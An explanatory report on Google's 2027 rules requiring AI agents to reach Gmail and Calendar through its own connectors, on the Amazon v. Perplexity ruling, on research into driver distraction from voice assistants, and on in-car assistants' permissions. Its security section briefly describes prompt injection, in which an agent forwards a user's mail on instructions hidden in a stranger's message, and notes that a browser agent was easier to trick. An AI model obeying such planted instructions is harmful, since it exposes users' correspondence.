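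### Google's rules of November 2026

Many assistants have reached Gmail and Google Calendar through the same programming interfaces as any other program. On 24 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 February 2027, AI agents must instead use either its MCP connectors, which run on Google's servers, or its command-line tool, which runs on the developer's or user's machine. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the requirement is in a new Workspace AI Tools Addendum to Google's terms for developers. Workspace is Google's name for its office services, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

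The main clause, which Smith quotes, applies to any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or an AI model. The clause mentions only a "Google MCP", but KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* (2026) confirms that the command-line tool is an accepted alternative. A nightly backup that uses no AI is unaffected. The definition probably covers a script someone writes to summarise their own inbox, though Google hasn't said how it will treat hobbyists.

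| Subject | What the rules say |
| --- | --- |
| Quotas | An agent that keeps calling the older interfaces gets only the lowest usage tier, even if its developer has paid for more |
| Use of data | Only for active tasks that the user has authorised |
| Disconnection | The developer must delete the data |
| Retention | Google can set a 30-day limit on search indexes, user profiles and similar material built from the data |
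| Training | No training, fine-tuning or testing of AI models on the data |
| Competition | No use of the data to build a rival to Workspace |
| Penalty | Google can restrict the tool's access or suspend the developer's account |

Under the retention limit, an assistant's maker could not keep a lasting index of the whole inbox to answer questions about, say, last year's contracts. It would have to rebuild the index every month or do without one. This would benefit people who write to the user, because their messages wouldn't stay in another company's index for years. The deletion rule may also require more than some makers do now. OpenAI, for example, keeps conversations that contain email after the user disconnects Gmail, and the clauses Smith quotes don't make clear whether such conversations count as Google data.

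Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) lists user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls among the features built into the two tools. A confirmation built into Google's connector doesn't depend on the assistant's developer adding one.

On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google's documentation for the Gmail connector now covered sending, replying to and forwarding email, along with four other mailbox tools and the scopes they require. Early accounts are already out of date on this point, including Smith's report a day earlier that only Google's partners could use the connector for those three actions. Developers who want an assistant that only writes drafts must therefore leave out the sending tools when they build it.

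### What the new route costs

According to Touil (2026), in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*, Google will start billing for the higher "Scaled" tier on 1 April 2027. That is two months after the rule takes effect. Paying developers will be charged from the first call, with no free allowance, according to gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*.

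The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the new route a "toll gate" and puts the price at $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. An assistant that made 100 requests a day for each user, or 3,000 a month, would cost its maker $0.30 to $1.50 per user each month. A company charging $20 a month could absorb that. The maker of a free assistant with a million users would owe $300,000 to $1.5 million a month, which could well determine whether the assistant stays free.

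The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that the controls could complicate building agents. Parekh expects the terms to change and sees them as a first offer in a negotiation over who gets paid.

A separate dispute that weekend made developers more nervous about depending on Google. Google had suspended a developer's entire account in a case involving Antigravity, its AI coding tool. After the backlash, it changed Antigravity's terms so that users who violate them lose access only to the coding tool and not to Gmail, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026). Those terms are separate from the Addendum.

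### Does security require a single route?

In *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, Google executives Thota and Calder (2026) make the case for Google's security, citing its record of protecting 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. Google can't inspect the code of every agent that connects to those accounts, but it can check and log every request that reaches its servers.

The case rests on the reasonable assumption that agents need closer control than other programs. An agent may forward the user's mail because of instructions in a stranger's message, while a backup program makes the same kind of request every night.

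It is less clear how much protection the connectors add. To tell a user what an email says, the model has to receive some version of its text, and any hidden instruction may come with it. Google says its connectors return summaries instead of raw data, mainly to reduce cost and delay. A summary might drop a malicious instruction, but it might also repeat it, or leave out a line of a contract that the user needed.

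Google also has to show why the route should be compulsory. If it were optional, careless developers might skip it, and their users would lose the confirmations and logs. But the system initially relies on developers to declare that their programs use AI. The Addendum forbids them to disguise an agent, though criminals are much less likely than honest companies to comply.

An agent can also avoid both the old and new interfaces by opening Gmail in a browser and clicking Send. This may be more dangerous, since Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to trick through the screen than through tools in the prompt injection tests. If people switch from connectors to browser agents because of the new rules, some of them will be less safe than before.

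### Google as gatekeeper and competitor

The argument that the rules harm competition starts with Google's own assistant, Gemini. It already works inside Gmail and Calendar, while rivals must accept Google's tools, prices and limits to reach the same messages.

Google's control over the list of tools is probably a greater threat to rivals than its fees. In the first days after the announcement, Anthropic's assistant could send email through its approved connection, but a small developer's assistant using Google's public connector could only leave a draft, even if the user had granted the same scope. The new documentation appears to close that gap. Google made both decisions, and neither the user nor the developer had a say in them. Smith's list of missing functions also included attachment downloads and notifications of new mail. Without notifications, an assistant has to keep checking the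 inbox, and each check uses some of its quota.

The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* reports that Google's command-line tool had earlier let any program that supports MCP use Workspace, including Claude's desktop app. Google probably wouldn't have built that tool if it were determined to keep rivals out. The limits on retention and training also protect people who never chose the assistant, whether or not they help Google's business.

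The ban on using the data to build a competing product is harder to defend on security grounds. A calendar service that learns from its users' appointments, with their permission, isn't dangerous merely because it competes with Google Calendar.

Users who switch email providers have to give a new address to everyone who writes to them and to every website that uses the old one to reset a password, unless they own their domain. Few people will do that to keep a particular assistant, so the risk of losing customers puts only weak pressure on Google.

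### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American case about shopping has come closest to deciding whether a user's permission is enough when the account provider objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

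Amazon won the first stage of its case against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the order of 9 March, in which Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems until the case was decided. She relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to be sent through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Power lost even though its users had agreed.

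The Ninth Circuit overturned Chesney's order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal law punishes a person who intentionally does so without authorisation. The judges drew on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, for the technical facts. Comet runs on the user's own machine and fetches the page from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's.

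The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. They added that the law is primarily criminal, so courts should interpret any ambiguity against liability. They warned that under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary shoppers might be guilty of helping Perplexity access the site illegally.

Amazon asked the US appeals court to rehear its case against Perplexity, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Google makes a similar argument for its own route. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

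Amazon then filed an amended complaint, the latest reported step in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Perplexity told the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted. Proving this could matter a great deal, because the judges expressly left open what they would decide if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the agent closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, though Parekh reports that the two companies were in talks by late November.

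The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, on the facts presented so far. It said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a shopper who uses a forbidden agent might break a contract without breaking the anti-hacking laws. The ruling also doesn't require websites to let agents in.

An assistant linked to Gmail is in a weaker legal position than Comet. It usually runs on its maker's servers, which contact Google's directly with a token that Google issued. If Google withdrew permission and the maker found a way to continue, the case would resemble Power Ventures more than Perplexity. Google may never need to sue, because it can stop accepting the token. The Perplexity ruling would be more useful to someone whose browser agent opens Gmail on their own computer, but they would still have to consider Google's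 terms.

### A right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that the law give account holders a limited right to have software act for them. Someone who is allowed to move a meeting by hand could choose an assistant to move it for them. The assistant would act as the user's representative, with no more authority than the user has, and the user could dismiss it at any time.

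Their economic model has three parties: the user, the assistant's maker and the platform. Each party invests before the three bargain over the benefits. The model splits the benefits according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three could join.

Control over access affects the maker's reason to invest, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the user, the assistant's maker and the platform can together produce benefits worth 90. If the platform can block the assistant, no one gets anything unless all three take part, and each receives 30. Now suppose the law stops the platform from blocking, and the user and the maker could produce 60 without a deal with it. The user and the maker then receive 40 each, and the platform receives 10. If the maker improves the assistant so that both totals rise by 6, it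 keeps 2 of the increase under platform control and 3 under user control, so it has more reason to make the improvement when the user has control.

Full user control creates a different problem in the model: the assistant's maker spends too little on preventing leaks of strangers' messages or overloading of the platform, because it doesn't bear all the harm they cause. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", which would protect access for assistants that met set standards for authorisation, security, audit records and restraint with data. The platform couldn't refuse such an assistant just because it was software, but it could still block any that failed to meet the standards.

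Google's rules contain many of the same requirements, but Google writes the standard, judges who meets it, competes with the applicants and doesn't promise to admit everyone who qualifies. Certification by an independent body would address much of the complaint about competition while keeping the security checks. Somebody would have to pay for it, however, and a slow or expensive process could shut out small developers as effectively as Google could.

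The proposed right wouldn't cover an assistant that ignored rate limits, got around security systems or exposed other people's data beyond what the task required, and it wouldn't oblige a provider to open all its programming interfaces. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control may be better where the risks to third parties are large, which matters for email because a mailbox is full of other people's messages. Their simulations illustrate the model with chosen values, not data from real disputes, so they can't show which arrangement would be best for Gmail.

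### Work accounts

An employee who presses "Allow" on a work account offers access to information the employer is responsible for. The mailbox may hold clients' contracts, colleagues' sick notes and plans for a merger. Under the GDPR, the employer normally needs a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. If an employee links the mailbox to a private assistant account, the employer probably has no such contract and may not know about the link. The access grants that Clockwise reportedly left behind show how easily an employer can lose track of such links.

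Google and Microsoft therefore let administrators decide before the employee does. The table shows the main controls for programs from other companies.

| What the administrator wants | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow an assistant for everyone | Mark it as trusted | Consent on behalf of the whole organisation |
| Allow it for some employees | Apply the setting to one part of the organisation | Assign it to named users or groups |
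| Narrow what it can reach | Permit only chosen scopes | Let employees consent only to permissions classed as low-impact |
| Review requests first | Block programs that nobody has reviewed, and let employees request access | Turn off employees' consent, and send requests to a reviewer |
| Block it | Mark it as blocked | Disable sign-in to it and revoke its permissions |

With these controls, a company could let a scheduling assistant see when employees are busy without giving it access to their email. But the administrator's approval doesn't override the provider's rules, so from February an agent that a company has approved for Gmail will still have to use Google's route. An IT department therefore needs to find out soon which of its approved assistants still call the older interfaces.

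Administrators can also connect a program without asking employees. Google and Microsoft both let them give one program access to every mailbox in an organisation, with no consent screen for the mailbox users. This suits backup programs and virus scanners, but an assistant that can search everyone's correspondence is riskier, because a manager could use it to find out who has been complaining. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to such access, given the employer's power over them, so a company needs another legal ground and has to tell its staff what it is doing.

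If a company blocks every assistant, employees who want help with a long email thread can still paste it into a private AI chat, where the administrator has no log and no grant to revoke. Most companies would probably do better to approve one assistant, give it calendar access first, and add mail scopes for the teams that need them.

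## What talking to an assistant does to a driver's attention

An employee may want to use a company-approved calendar assistant on the drive to work. The electric-car maker Rivian has an assistant that can change appointments in a linked Google Calendar, and it gives "Move my meeting with Tim to 7pm" as an example request. Rivian's *New Software* describes this as "safer and easier" than using a phone. It's probably easier, but its safety depends on how much attention the conversation takes from the road and on what the driver would have done without the assistant.

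### Eyes, hands and mind

Researchers distinguish three main kinds of distraction. Visual distraction is looking away from the road, manual distraction is taking a hand off the wheel to use a device, and cognitive distraction is thinking about something other than driving. Typing a new meeting time into a phone involves all three.

Talking to an assistant removes most of the need to look at and touch a screen, because the driver doesn't have to find the event or type. But the driver still has to remember which meeting to move, put the request into words, listen to the reply and judge whether the assistant has understood. A driver who is wondering whether someone can make a 7pm meeting may react late to a braking car even while looking straight at it.

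Voice control doesn't always keep a driver's eyes on the road. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016) found that many drivers glanced at the car's displays during voice tasks, although the tasks didn't require it. They spent less time looking at the road and mirrors than when they were only driving.

Cognitive distraction is harder to measure, because a camera can't record it. Researchers often use the Detection Response Task. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on near the driver's eye or a device vibrates against the skin, and the driver presses a switch. Slower responses and more missed signals suggest that the driver has less attention to spare. The measure is indirect, because driving safely doesn't require noticing these signals.

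### The AAA Foundation's tests

The best-known research on talking to cars comes from University of Utah psychologists working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to American motoring clubs. They rated tasks on a scale from 1, for driving with no other task, to 5, for driving while solving sums and memorising words. To place a task on the scale, they combined measures such as reaction times and the drivers' own ratings of effort into one score, x:

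rating = 1 + 4 × (x − x for driving only) / (x for sums and words − x for driving only)

A rating of 3 is therefore halfway between the two. It doesn't mean that the task triples the risk of a crash.

In *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile II* (2014), Strayer, Turrill and colleagues tested the same email and calendar tasks with 45 people in a laboratory, 41 in a driving simulator and 40 in a real car on residential streets in Salt Lake City. The table gives the ratings from that study, plus one for phone calls from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015).

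| Task while driving | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Simple commands, such as changing the radio station | 1.88 |
| Listening to emails and texts | 2.18 |
| Talking on a phone | 2.3 |
| Using a voice menu that never misheard | 2.83 |
| Listening to emails and texts and dictating replies | 3.08 |
| Using a voice menu that made errors | 3.67 |
| Using Siri for texts, social media and calendar changes | 4.15 |

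An experimenter simulated the email system by listening to the driver and carrying out each command, so there were no speech-recognition errors. Dictating replies was still harder than a phone call. Replacing the computerised voice with a recorded human one made no systematic difference.

Siri, Apple's assistant, did worse even though drivers never had to touch or look at the phone. It sometimes required exact wording, and drivers had to start again to correct a dictated message. Two people crashed in the simulator while using it. The Siri task mixed calendar changes with texts and social media posts, so calendar changes alone might have rated lower.

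Siri and the menus were much older than today's assistants. Errors raised the rating for menus from 2.83 to 3.67, so an assistant that understands people better should be less demanding to use. But better speech recognition can't remove the effort of deciding what to write. In the test with perfect recognition, composing replies accounted for about 45% of the added workload.

### Twenty-seven seconds

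The team's next study tested the voice systems of ten 2015 car models with 257 drivers aged 21 to 70. The drivers made calls, dialled numbers and tuned the radio at up to 25 mph, then took the car home for five days to practise before repeating the test. Ratings averaged 3.34 and ranged from 2.37 for the Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 for the Mazda 6, so the system's design mattered a great deal. Even after practising, drivers responded to the signals 41.8% more slowly while using the voice system than while only driving. Older drivers' responses slowed more than younger drivers' did.

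Drivers also remained slower after they had finished. Strayer and colleagues could still detect the effect 27 seconds later, and they fitted this curve to the average response times:

response time in milliseconds ≈ 806 × n^(−0.1878)

Here n is 1 for the first three seconds after the task, 2 for the next three, and so on. The curve gives about 806 milliseconds immediately after the task and 533 in the last three seconds of the 27-second period. More than half of that improvement happens in the first nine seconds.

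At 65 mph, a car travels about 780 metres in 27 seconds, though the driver can still react during that time. Reaction times at the beginning and end of the curve differ by about a quarter of a second, in which a car at that speed covers eight metres. That could be enough to cause a collision, but only if something happens that the driver must react to at once. The researchers did not test anyone at 65 mph.

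Some of the delay may have come from the experiment, because the drivers knew another task was coming. But *The Smartphone and the Driver's Cognitive Workload* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015) found a similar after-effect, lasting up to 20 seconds, with the phone assistants of Apple, Google and Microsoft. A driver who dictates an email at a red light may therefore still be slower to react when the light turns green.

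### What cameras in ordinary cars recorded

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars and record months of ordinary driving. They then compare what drivers were doing just before a crash with what they were doing at other times, usually reporting the result as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the activity was no more common before crashes than in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, a ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

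*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from 3,593 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. The researchers compared the six seconds before each of 566 crashes with similar periods when the same driver was on the road in similar conditions and did not crash. This controls for the possibility that people who text are worse drivers.

Texting had an odds ratio of 2.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.63. Talking on a hand-held phone had a ratio of 1.16, but the interval ran from 0.50 to 2.70, so the data fit anything from half to nearly three times the normal risk. Hands-free calls were too rare in the recordings to assess.

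Other naturalistic studies have had similar results. In the research summarised by Virginia Tech (2009), talking or listening raised car drivers' risk much less than dialling or texting did. The university's transportation institute, VTTI (2013), reported that reaching for a phone, dialling and texting tripled the risk of a crash. In that study, hands-free use without handling the phone didn't raise the risk of crashes and near-crashes.

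Owens and colleagues report that one naturalistic study found an odds ratio of 0.1 for running into the car ahead while talking on a phone. That would mean phone calls prevent 90% of such collisions, which is hard to believe. The study counted near-crashes as well as crashes, which the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV warns can bias the results. It also compared talking with all other driving, including driving while texting, which makes talking look safer than a comparison with attentive driving would.

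A 1997 study of phone records found that drivers' crash risk was about four times as high as usual during calls, with no sign that hands-free phones were safer. A 2005 study of injured drivers, also based on phone records, found a similar increase. Neither study could fully account for traffic and weather.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the driver talks. On an ordinary journey, drivers can wait for a quiet stretch of road, leave a bigger gap to the car ahead, or stop talking at a difficult junction. They may be just as slow to notice a signal while talking but have fewer emergencies to react to. Talking can also help a tired driver. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who began a verbal task near the end of an 80- to 90-minute drive kept to their lane better.

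Laboratory workload therefore doesn't measure crash risk, but the naturalistic results don't show that every spoken task is safe. Most of those results concern phone calls, and in the Utah tests, dictating replies to email was more demanding than a call. The naturalistic recordings also predate assistants that can hold a conversation.

Bálint, in *Multitasking additional-to-driving*, found that drivers doing several other things at once had a higher risk of real crashes, as simulator studies had suggested. The risk figures for talking alone may therefore be too low for someone who drinks coffee while talking to an assistant.

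### Tests of conversational assistants

The most relevant recent road test is reported in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 32 drivers aged 18 to 60 in Maryland, excluded six, and had the other 26 talk to Google's Gemini Live through the car's screen. The route avoided highways and had speed limits of 45 mph or less. Drivers wore a device on the collarbone that vibrated every few seconds and glasses that tracked their eyes.

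The drivers also made hands-free calls, did the test with sums and words, and spent five minutes only following on-screen directions. In a short Gemini exchange, the driver asked for one thing and got one answer.

| Task | Average length | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following directions only | 5 minutes | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
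| Hands-free call | About 1.5 minutes | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Gemini Live, short exchange | 35 seconds | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | Just over 2 minutes | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Sums and words | 6 minutes | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call. Response times averaged 0.99 seconds in the longer conversations, compared with 0.89 seconds when drivers only followed directions. Drivers didn't miss more signals as a conversation went on, at least in the first six minutes.

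The short exchange is probably the closest to a quick calendar change. Drivers spent the least total time looking at the screen during this exchange, but only because it was so short. They looked at the screen for about 16% of it, roughly twice the share in longer conversations. One likely reason is that they had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini. Between glances at the screen, they looked back at the road for 3.9 seconds on average, but earlier research suggests that drivers need about six seconds to regain a full picture of the traffic.

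Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe use of such assistants in cars, but their evidence doesn't go that far because they measured attention, not crashes. Their argument also assumes that hands-free calls are safe, which the naturalistic studies suggest but don't prove. Google funded the research, employs two of the five authors and contributed to the decision to submit it for publication. Google's involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a replication by researchers without a stake in the product would be valuable.

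Bond and colleagues had 40 people drive a simulator with a ChatGPT-based agent, with an agent that followed a script, and with no agent. Drivers kept a steadier position in the lane and accelerated more smoothly when talking to the ChatGPT-based agent than in the other two conditions. They also preferred that agent to the scripted one.

During a conversation, a driver can steer more steadily but pay attention to less of their surroundings, and so miss a cyclist at the side of the road. *What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving?* found that drivers on a real highway drifted from their lane slightly less during a conversation than in normal driving, and considerably more during a visual task. In another road experiment, described by Owens and colleagues, drivers who solved maths problems over a hands-free phone looked straight ahead more and scanned their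 surroundings less. They also braked hard more often when the problems were most difficult.

Neither of the recent tests included email or calendar tasks, so the 2014 experiments with Siri and the simulated email system remain the most direct evidence on those tasks. No published test appears to have measured drivers' attention while a current assistant reads out an inbox, takes down a reply or moves a meeting. Such a test should include exchanges that go wrong, such as when the assistant finds two events with Tim and has to ask which one the driver meant.

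### What the official guidelines limit

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, published voluntary guidelines for built-in screens in 2013. They limit each glance away from the road to two seconds, and the total time looking away during a task to 12 seconds. An older industry standard allows a total of 20 seconds. NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice systems but has never published them.

Researchers often apply the limits for screens to voice. The 12-second standard says that at least 85% of drivers should stay within the limit. The short Gemini exchanges met this standard, but the longer conversations did not, although they averaged less than 12 seconds. Both types of exchange met the 20-second standard.

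Limits on glances are a poor test of cognitive distraction. In the Gemini study, drivers doing sums and memorising words had the shortest glances but missed the most signals. Under a rule based only on glance length, the hardest mental task would rank as the safest. A limit on total looking time has a different flaw, because a long conversation can exceed it through brief glances spread over several minutes.

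The European Union relies more on watching the driver. A 2008 European Commission recommendation asks makers to design displays that drivers can take in with a few brief glances, and to let drivers set the pace of an interaction, but it gives no limits in seconds. Since July 2026, every new car registered in the EU has had to warn drivers who keep their eyes off the road for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. These systems follow the driver's gaze, so they wouldn't warn someone who is looking at the road but thinking about an email.

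### Is a voice-controlled calendar safer than a phone?

Rivian's claim is plausible for a driver who would otherwise have picked up a phone. Texting roughly doubled the odds of a crash in the naturalistic data, and changing an appointment by hand involves similar looking and typing. In a simulator study that Owens and colleagues cite, drivers who entered a destination into a phone by voice drove better than those who typed it, but both groups responded to signals worse than when they were only driving. But voice doesn't always help. In another simulator study, drivers' speed and lane position varied more than normal whether they texted by hand or by speech.

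Without a voice assistant, many drivers would wait until they arrived or stopped somewhere safe rather than use a phone, so for them a spoken request adds distraction. Rivian compares its feature only with using a phone and cites no evidence. There also appears to be no study of what drivers would do if they couldn't use a voice assistant.

A simple model shows what such a study would need to find out. Let s be the share of spoken requests that replace typing on a phone, T the extra crash risk from typing one request, and V the extra risk from speaking one. Suppose that the remaining drivers would have waited at no risk. The feature then prevents more crashes than it causes if:

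s × T > V

Owens and colleagues estimated that texting added 122% to the normal crash risk and that talking on a hand-held phone added 16%. If a spoken request were as risky as such a call and took the same time as typing, a rough calculation suggests that the feature would reduce crashes overall if more than 13% of requests replaced typing. If speaking took twice as long, the threshold would be 26%.

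These thresholds are low enough to make Rivian's claim look reasonable, but the figure for talking is very uncertain. At the upper end of its confidence interval, talking would add 170%, more than the estimate for texting, and the feature would increase crashes even if every request replaced typing. At the lower end, talking would make driving safer. A calendar request also differs from a phone call, so this calculation can't settle the question.

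The comparison would be less favourable if the assistant made a mistake. Rivian warns on its page that the assistant may be inaccurate and tells users to check critical information independently. A driver who checks while driving still has to look at a screen, and one who waits until the car is parked could have made the change then.

Most calendar changes can wait until the end of a journey. Telling six people that the driver will be late for a meeting is a better reason to use the assistant while driving, because the message is useless once the meeting has started. It also takes less thought than replying to a complicated email, since the driver already knows what to say.

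### Drivers who supervise the car

Some cars, including those with Ford's BlueCruise or General Motors' Super Cruise, can steer and control their speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver still has to watch the road and take over immediately if the system makes a mistake. In more automated cars, drivers may look away for a time but must take over when the car alerts them.

Talking to an assistant while the car steers might help a driver stay alert, which is hard because watching a machine drive is dull. But a driver who is composing an email reply may take longer to notice that the car is drifting towards a barrier. Cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road can't detect this distraction, for the same reason that the European warning systems can't.

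The studies described so far offer little evidence about automated driving. The cameras recorded ordinary driving before these systems went on sale, and Bond and colleagues deliberately simulated a car with no automation. Steadier lane keeping is also irrelevant when the car does the steering.

Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, tested a conversational assistant with 28 people in a simulated automated car. But their assistant talked to the driver about taking over, so the conversation directed attention to the road. A conversation about a budget review would draw attention away from it. There appears to be no test of email or calendar tasks with people supervising today's hands-free systems. If the after-effect of up to 27 seconds also applies to these drivers, they could still be slow to take over after the conversation has ended.

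## Permission and privacy inside a moving car

Google and the carmaker Rivian haven't waited for such tests. In 2026, both gave drivers assistants that can read email aloud and move appointments. Both companies say much more about what these assistants can do than about when the assistants ask the driver before acting.

### What the products do

Rivian released its assistant for the R1T pickup and R1S SUV in May 2026, to owners with a connectivity subscription or a trial. According to Rivian's support page, owners link Google Calendar in the phone app, where they sign in to Google and approve access. The link is off by default. The app saves the choice to the driver's profile and applies it to any Rivian that person drives, according to release notes copied by Rivian Roamer, a tracking site for owners. Once the calendar is linked, the assistant can create and reschedule events, or navigate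 to them.

An October update added Gmail to Rivian's assistant. The update notes in *Rivian Software Update 2026.36* (Castillo, 2026) mention reading, searching and summarising email "hands-free while driving", but not sending it. The same update brought the assistant to Rivian's newer SUV, the R2 (Lambert, 2026, *Rivian R2 gets live Pet Cam in update, AI assistant, and more*).

Drivers can use Google's assistant, Gemini, through Android Auto, Apple's CarPlay or "Google built-in". The first two show phone apps on the car's screen, while Google built-in runs in the car itself. Gemini came to Android Auto in late 2025 and could already find a hotel's address in Gmail or summarise unread messages, according to Google's *Gemini is here for Android Auto*. On 20 October 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence, an optional setting that lets Gemini use the user's Gmail, Calendar, Photos and other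 Google data to answer questions.

If a user has turned on Personal Intelligence in the Gemini phone app, the preference carries over to the car (Sood, 2026, *Your Android Auto experience is getting a personal touch from Gemini*). This saves some setup, but someone who turned it on while using their phone probably wasn't thinking about passengers. Google doesn't offer the setting to under-18s or work accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria.

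On 1 December, Gemini on Android Auto also became able to summarise long emails, star messages and reschedule events. *Gemini on Android Auto can now summarize long emails, star messages* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks Gemini to update the calendar after someone emails to say that an appointment is now an hour later.

CarPlay got the full Gemini app on 11 November. Dnistran reports in *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay* that the app can go through the driver's inbox and calendar if the driver has enabled the permissions. The driver has to tap an icon to start Gemini, because on CarPlay only Apple's Siri responds to a wake word.

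| Product | How the user links the account | Does a phone setting carry into the car? | Does it ask before changing the calendar? | What it blocks while moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivian Assistant | Google sign-in in Rivian's phone app | Yes, through the driver profile | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini on Android Auto | Gemini settings on the phone | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
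| Gemini on CarPlay | Gemini app on the iPhone, after using its Live voice mode at least once | Yes, it uses the app's permissions | Launch reports describe only reading | Not stated |
| Gemini in cars with Google built-in | Google sign-in on the car's display | Personal Intelligence was still to come in October | Not stated | Google asks users to change settings only when parked |

"Not stated" means that Rivian's support page and release notes don't mention whether the assistant confirms a change before making it. It may well do so. An owner can find out by creating a test event with no guests and asking the assistant to move it while the car is in the driveway.

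The companies have been clearer about other limits. Google Meet offers only audio calls on CarPlay (Google, 2026). *Rivian AI Agents From Companies Like Anthropic Are Coming* (Castillo, 2026) reports that Rivian plans to admit agents from other companies, such as Anthropic, but that its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, has ruled out letting them control braking or steering. These rules address the obvious physical dangers, but a calendar assistant is much more likely to send four colleagues a wrong notice than to cause physical harm.

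Developers of voice chatbots need a special entitlement from Apple to run their apps in CarPlay, as MacRumors' *Apple CarPlay Will Soon Get a Fourth AI Chatbot* (2026) notes. Apple could set a common rule by making spoken confirmation before calendar changes a condition of that entitlement.

### What a driver can't check

Most safeguards for a linked account are designed for a user who is looking at a screen. Someone at a desk can reread a list of permissions or compare two calendar events side by side. A driver hears the details one after another and has to remember the first while listening to the second. At about 150 words a minute, a 300-word draft takes two minutes to hear. If the second sentence promises a client the wrong delivery date, the driver has to remember the mistake until the end or interrupt and explain where it was.

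Drivers also have a strong reason to say yes, because a question from the assistant distracts them from the traffic and "yes" is usually the quickest way to end the distraction. Even at a desk, people approve many requests without reading them properly, so a "yes" from someone joining a motorway is weak evidence that they agreed to the details. The driver may also have been saying "yes" to a passenger.

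When a change requested by voice needs approval, ChatGPT sends the user to on-screen controls. In a moving car, the driver must then look at the screen or leave the change unapproved. Leaving it unapproved is usually fine, as long as the assistant makes clear that nothing has changed. Rivian's assistant used to stay silent if the connection dropped during a request, so a driver could have arrived believing that a meeting had moved. According to Rivian Roamer's copy of the notes, the assistant now tells the driver when this happens.

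### Two Tims and two time zones

Rivian's sample request, "Move my meeting with Tim to 7pm", is easy if the calendar contains one Tim. But a driver on the way from Chicago to Detroit, which is an hour ahead, might have a catch-up with Tim Okafor on Thursday and a design review the same day with four guests, including Tim Reyes. The driver wants to move the catch-up to 7pm Detroit time.

| Event the assistant picks | 7pm in Detroit | 7pm in Chicago |
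| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch-up with Tim Okafor | Correct | An hour later than the driver expects |
| Design review | Four guests get a notice they shouldn't have | The same, and the hour is wrong too |

If the assistant has a 90% chance of choosing the right event and an independent 90% chance of choosing the right time zone, it has an 81% chance of getting both right. The calendar server would accept the change even if one or both choices were wrong.

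Asking for confirmation may not help. "Shall I move your meeting with Tim to 7pm?" sounds right in all four cases, so even an attentive driver would approve the wrong one. The question has to include the details that distinguish the cases, here the event's title and the city. Ordinary software can find these by comparing the search results. The assistant could leave out the surname if there were only one Tim, and it needs to name a city only when the car and the calendar are in different time zones.

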